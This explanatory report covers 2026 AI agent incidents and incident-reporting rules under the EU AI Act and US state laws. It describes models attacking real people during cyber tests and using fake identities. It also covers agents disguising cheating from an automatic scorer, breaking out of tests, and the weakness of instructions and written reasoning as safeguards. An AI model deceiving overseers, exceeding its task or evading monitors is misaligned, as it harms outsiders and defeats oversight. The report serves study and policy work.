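In October the institute and Anthropic published separate studies of the same transcripts, after sharing their findings with each other. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees that nine runs affected real people and organisations, and both studies found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute's researchers put more weight on "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on.

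The main experiment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of a simulation. On long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was real or that the network was the live internet. They then either let the agent continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

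After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but any rate clearly above zero is alarming. A mistaken belief about the maintainer therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

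The two organisations part ways over newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

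Anthropic's later models look far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree on whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the difference. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model respects its limits, in only 2% of runs. The later models raised it much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

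Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation from its separate study of its own four break-ins, where extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation not used in the training. That shows training can help, but not how much of the improvement in the institute's scenarios it explains. The institute's caution seems the better position until someone tests the newer models in a setting they do not recognise. The figure for GPT-6 Astra needs similar care, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

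### Is written reasoning a confession?

A model's own explanation of its behavior can mislead investigators. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets in those break-ins because it believed they were part of a simulation. Claude had written many times that they were. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew the claim and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from its statements alone.

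Several tests changed the investigators' view. In one, they showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had treated 72% of the results as part of the simulation in its reasoning. This comparison is suggestive but not decisive, because the prompt had told the model that it had no internet access, and a sensible reader would also take that into account when interpreting the results.

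In a second test, which gave stronger evidence, Anthropic restarted the model just before the model committed to its harmful plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model stopped using the original route only when it was told bluntly that the host was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

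Follow-up questions have the same weakness as written reasoning. Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When an answer acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why the model was continuing, the next answer switched to certainty that everything was simulated in 56% of cases. An investigator who asked only once, with one wording, could therefore have received an unrepresentative answer.

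Written reasoning remains useful. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they could not have understood the UK incident without it, and Anthropic still trusts it more than its newer tools for reading a model's internal activity, because researchers have more experience with it. Investigators can use it as a source of leads to check.

The same experiments suggest that corrective actions that rely on instructions can become less effective as a task continues. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% after three more turns of the model's own work. Reviewers who recommend adding a warning to the prompt would need to test it late in a long task as well as at the start.

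### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

The car's cameras and sensors had recorded almost everything. The engineering firm Exponent later concluded from these records that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this behaviour. The technical investigation was more straightforward than in either of the agent cases because the records were detailed and the faulty decision was easy to find.

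Regulators received a far less complete account. Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day and played a video of the crash. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but those at the meeting did not mention it. They meant the video to show it, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the end. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and it received the full video on 13 October. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

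California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, and the chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing its cost and growing competition, so the crash was probably only one of the reasons.

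Quinn Emanuel's report harshly criticized Cruise's leadership and its hostility to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise made its admission to prosecutors. A hired investigator can be thorough and critical and still reach a milder conclusion on the point most damaging to its client. Good logs did not protect the regulators, who depended on Cruise to tell them what the logs contained.

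### Who should investigate?

An organisation's own staff have to start the investigation, because nobody else can act quickly enough. The UK institute stopped its agents within an hour of the alert, whereas an outside team would still have been arranging access. Internal staff also know which settings are unusual and which logs exist. However, Anthropic attributed its mistaken first account partly to its wish to disclose the break-ins promptly. First accounts should therefore be clearly labelled as preliminary and include a date for revision.

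Conflicts of interest usually do more damage through the choice of questions than through lies. OpenAI gave its investigators unusually full transcripts but excluded its own safeguards from the inquiry. The UK institute was also judging its own test and could have blamed the model for everything, but it published a list of its own mistakes, which makes the rest of its account more believable. Investigations benefit when two organisations with different interests work from the same transcripts. In this case, the institute had reason to examine Anthropic's training closely, and Anthropic had reason to do the same with the institute's settings.

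METR's independence is open to dispute. It took no payment for the Hugging Face inquiry, but OpenAI supplied the computing power, could redact the report and can decide whether to invite METR again. METR states that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have given it access and computing power for its research. One commenter argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. That is a fair criticism of the arrangement, because a company that dislikes a report can refuse the next one. It is too harsh on the findings, which embarrassed OpenAI. The company also invited the team back twice when the first data proved insufficient, and the investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

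Better terms can reduce the problem. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its four break-ins runs for at least eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The UK institute is also giving METR its transcripts for a separate review.

All of this is still voluntary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Transport investigations go further, because the US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence. Manufacturers can contribute data and expertise, but the board writes the analysis and probable cause itself.

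The operator of an AI system and outside investigators could divide the work in a similar way even without a new law. The operator would contain the incident, preserve the evidence and give the investigators a full copy. The investigators would choose the period to examine, the questions and the tests, use an AI system from another company to read large volumes of evidence, and return a few months later to check the fixes. For a hospital, a team from another hospital group could investigate, as long as the contract with the AI provider already guarantees access to the model and its logs.

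## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast?

The EU and three US states have passed laws that require some AI companies to report incidents, but these laws cover different companies and events. They leave out most near misses, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law covered the attack on Hugging Face.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act puts the main duty on the provider of a high-risk system. The provider must report every serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where it happened. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. It has ten days to report a death. It has 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment,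 or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

These are the latest permitted dates, but the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The time limit starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, or in some cases when the deployer does. Under Article 26, a hospital that notices a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report.

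The provider must also investigate without delay and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before making a change that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, but it doesn't need their permission. The practical course is to send a short first report announcing the planned fix, save a copy of the faulty version, and then install the fix. Switching the system off should not need advance notice, because it leaves the faulty version intact. The authority has seven days after receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

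The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### What "directly or indirectly" means

A serious incident can lead to harm "directly or indirectly", and under the Commission's draft guidance, harm that happens through someone else's decision is indirect. So a nurse's failure to notice the wrong morphine dose would not release the provider from its duty to report if the overdose would not have happened without the tool. It is less clear whether an overdose counts as serious harm when the patient recovers the same day. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all, which drew broad criticism from industry.

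According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), providers would have to report infringements of fundamental rights only if they are significant and on a large scale. A provider would probably not have to report that a benefits office's model wrongly flagged one family for fraud, but probably would if the model flagged thousands of families because of their nationality. This threshold excludes minor complaints, but a large-scale infringement may look like a series of minor complaints until someone groups them by cause.

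Where another EU law already requires incident reports, Article 73 usually adds only the duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. This applies to medical devices, and to systems in the Act's eight listed areas whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties. If the dosing tool is a medical device, its provider would report the overdose under the device rules instead. The draft takes a narrow view of rights, so few hospital incidents are likely to be reported under the AI Act, and anyone counting AI failures in European hospitals will need the device reports too. It is less clear which other reporting duties are equivalent. In *AI Act* (2025), the notice that accompanied the draft, the European Commission asked the public for examples of how the different reporting rules interact.

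Some providers will report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires this when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model. For example, OpenAI would report to the AI Office if it sold a recruitment tool based on its own model, but a start-up that built the same tool on OpenAI's model would report to a national authority. Providers of medical devices or systems for critical infrastructure would also report to a national authority.

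### When does the duty begin?

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. No final version appears to have been published by early December. Latham & Watkins expected it to apply from 2 August 2026. Providers can use the draft to prepare, though details such as the "large scale" test may still change.

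Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that obligations the July amendment does not address keep their original dates. The amendment did not change Article 73, so the article formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for products. In practice, providers will have to report incidents only from those later dates.

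Some older systems may never come under the reporting duty, because the exemption for systems already on the market covers reporting as well as logging. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units under the exemption. A dosing tool sold to private hospitals from July 2028 could therefore stay outside Article 73 as long as its design did not change significantly.

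### General-purpose models

A separate duty already applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most powerful general-purpose models. Under Article 55, their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from a code of practice that companies can choose to sign. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them:

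- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It may combine similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

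The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states require the developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents". A hospital does not report under these laws, and neither does a company that merely builds a dosing tool on somebody else's model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that all three laws define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

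- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

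Only the fourth kind can occur without actual harm. The table compares these laws with the EU's:

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
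| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Now |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Now |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | January 2027 |
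| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | January 2027 |

New York and Illinois have much shorter deadlines than the EU for most incidents, but a developer will rarely have to meet them. For example, if thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a company that had signed the EU code would have five days to tell the AI Office, but would not have to tell any of the three states.

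A short deadline also does little to prevent slow detection, because the time limit generally starts when the company discovers the incident. The Philadelphia police heard about Claude's false tip 81 days after the model sent it, but Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected the tip only in late September, about one to two weeks before it told them. Although none of the laws in the table seems to cover such a tip, Anthropic could have met a 15-day limit, but probably not a 72-hour one. A regulator that wants early warnings therefore also has to set monitoring standards, or at least require companies to report when each incident began.

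### What the federal government asks for

No federal law requires AI companies in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes several narrower rules that can apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, and some federal laws do the same in health care and finance. If a company discovers alarming behaviour in a test and nobody suffers a loss, it may have no clear duty to tell anyone. Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

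The White House's new task force on AI incidents, the Super Intelligence Force, has said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm, Hoefer writes. It was responding to an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August 2026, after a practice form failed to load. None went through, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. A few days after responding, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report when agents break out, so the demand seems to be political pressure without a legal penalty.

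The day after Michael's appointment, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. They may also be useful to deployers:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and secure the monitors. |
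| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before agents resume work. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with the people affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

Several of the recommendations match failures in the 2026 incidents. Developers should limit communication between agents to intended channels, send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They should also give outsiders a way to report incidents, which would help a police department that receives a strange tip. Hoefer adds that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis, and creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

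NIST IR 8621, the report on the agency's May workshop, covers attacks on AI systems, harm from misuse, and agents that exceed their instructions. It creates no duties and sets no deadlines, though NIST plans to update its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents.

### The Hugging Face incident in California

According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, Californian officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its three conditions in July:

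1. **Did the models deceive OpenAI to get around its controls?** Arguably yes, though at the time nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside inquiry later found that they had tried to disguise their cheating from the automatic scorer, which makes this condition easier to meet.
2. **Did this happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour?** Again, arguably yes. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack set targets, and it had not planned for an attack on a real company.
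3. **Did it show a materially increased catastrophic risk?** This is the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was a long way from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

The officials' conclusion is a reasonable reading of the law, because all three conditions must hold. A state might still want to be warned when about 700 agents join an attack without instructions, but "materially increased" is vague enough for a developer to argue that this incident doesn't meet it.

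Arnold and Llerena object mainly that a company may need a full investigation to determine whether an event meets these conditions. A report is supposed to help the government start asking questions, so it makes little sense to require a full investigation before the company reports. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary.

### The Hugging Face incident in the EU

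OpenAI notified the AI Office, but it is unclear whether it had to. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the attack probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duty in Article 55 covers models already on the market. The model that did most of the damage was unreleased and in an internal test. Fischer and Presta add that the attack arguably did not cause any of the harms in the definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding.

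There are also arguments that the incident was reportable. The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026). An agent that escapes from a closed test and attacks a real company has arguably brought the test into the real world, though the Act does not address this case. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and if it was already on the EU market, that would weaken the argument that only an unreleased model was involved. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

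OpenAI had another reason to report because it has signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. Its notification therefore reveals little about what the Act itself requires. The legal basis for a second report, about OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki, is also unclear. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation the company was fulfilling.

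The AI Office's power to ask further questions may matter more than the original notification. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the office gained its enforcement powers. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission is asking how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices, as well as about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

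### Should companies have to report near misses?

One argument for stronger rules is that companies have been slow to disclose incidents without them. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had broken into its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

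GovAI published seven recommendations in September 2026:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.
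7. Require plans for fixing failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, because it would apply whether or not a model had been released. The attack also illustrates the fourth recommendation. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in, but the public did not learn whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward five days later.

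Near misses are harder, because there could be far too many reports to read. If a developer's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and one in 100,000 ended in a near miss (both figures are invented), the developer would have to report 36,500 near misses a year. Three such developers would send more reports than NASA's aviation reporting system received in 2023. NHTSA decided against requiring near-miss reports for automated vehicles partly because of the extra work for companies.

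To reduce the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports within days only for the most severe events, and accepting a short notice while the company is still containing the problem. Companies could cover other events in periodic reports and combine similar ones. The less a report has to contain, the more kinds of event a law can reasonably include. A monthly summary could give the number of near misses of each type and the number of tasks, so the regulator could calculate a rate. Companies could then write a full report only if few safeguards had remained between the event and serious harm.

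Mandatory reporting can also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a company that searches hundreds of millions of old transcripts will find more to report than one that doesn't. Arnold and Llerena would counter this with minimum requirements for risk assessments. Voluntary reports could cover events that are hard to define in law. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed a system that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, much as aviation does. The railways' experience suggests that few companies may use a voluntary channel, so it would be a poor replacement for mandatory reports of serious incidents.

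### Confidentiality and safe harbours

A useful report may reveal trade secrets or describe a weakness that attackers could still exploit. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules but warn against too much secrecy. Some state laws limit a state's ability to share what it learns from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, even when federal agencies are better able to act on the information. Other companies may need technical details of a weakness to protect themselves, while the public mainly needs to know what happened and how the developer responded.

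Companies also worry about legal exposure. Hoefer observes that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. These details would help prevent the next incident, but also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Although the EU says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, the facts in it may still be used in court.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers in a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

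Whether a safe harbour is a good idea depends on what it protects against. A regulator could waive its own fines, as the FAA does for honest mistakes that pilots report promptly. Barring lawsuits would be much harder to justify, since a company like Hugging Face could lose its claim just because its attacker's developer had reported quickly. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but allow courts to use the original logs. Victims could then still prove their case, and engineers could write openly about what they thought had gone wrong. The protection should probably not cover companies that report late or leave out important facts, as Cruise did.

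### Preserving evidence and independent inquiries

An incident report is of limited use if the evidence is gone by the time anyone reads it. The July amendment lets the AI Office order companies to keep data and documents for the AI systems it supervises, but a company that has not received such an order may already have deleted important evidence when an incident comes to light. This is a good argument for GovAI's proposal to specify in advance what developers must preserve. The list should include the logs and a copy of the model that investigators can run under supervision, which the investigators at OpenAI did not have. Requiring developers to keep everything would be excessive, because it would conflict with data protection and create a valuable target for thieves.

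Neither the EU nor California required an independent investigation of the attack. Küsters points out that aviation accidents are investigated independently, whether they happen during test flights or ordinary operations, and suggests that AI needs something similar. The main practical objection is that there probably aren't enough qualified people to investigate every near miss this way. Even the limited inquiry at OpenAI took three specialists and a large amount of computing power. A law could reserve independent inquiries for cases in which an agent harmed or attacked outsiders, or in which only luck prevented serious harm, and let the investigators choose their own questions.
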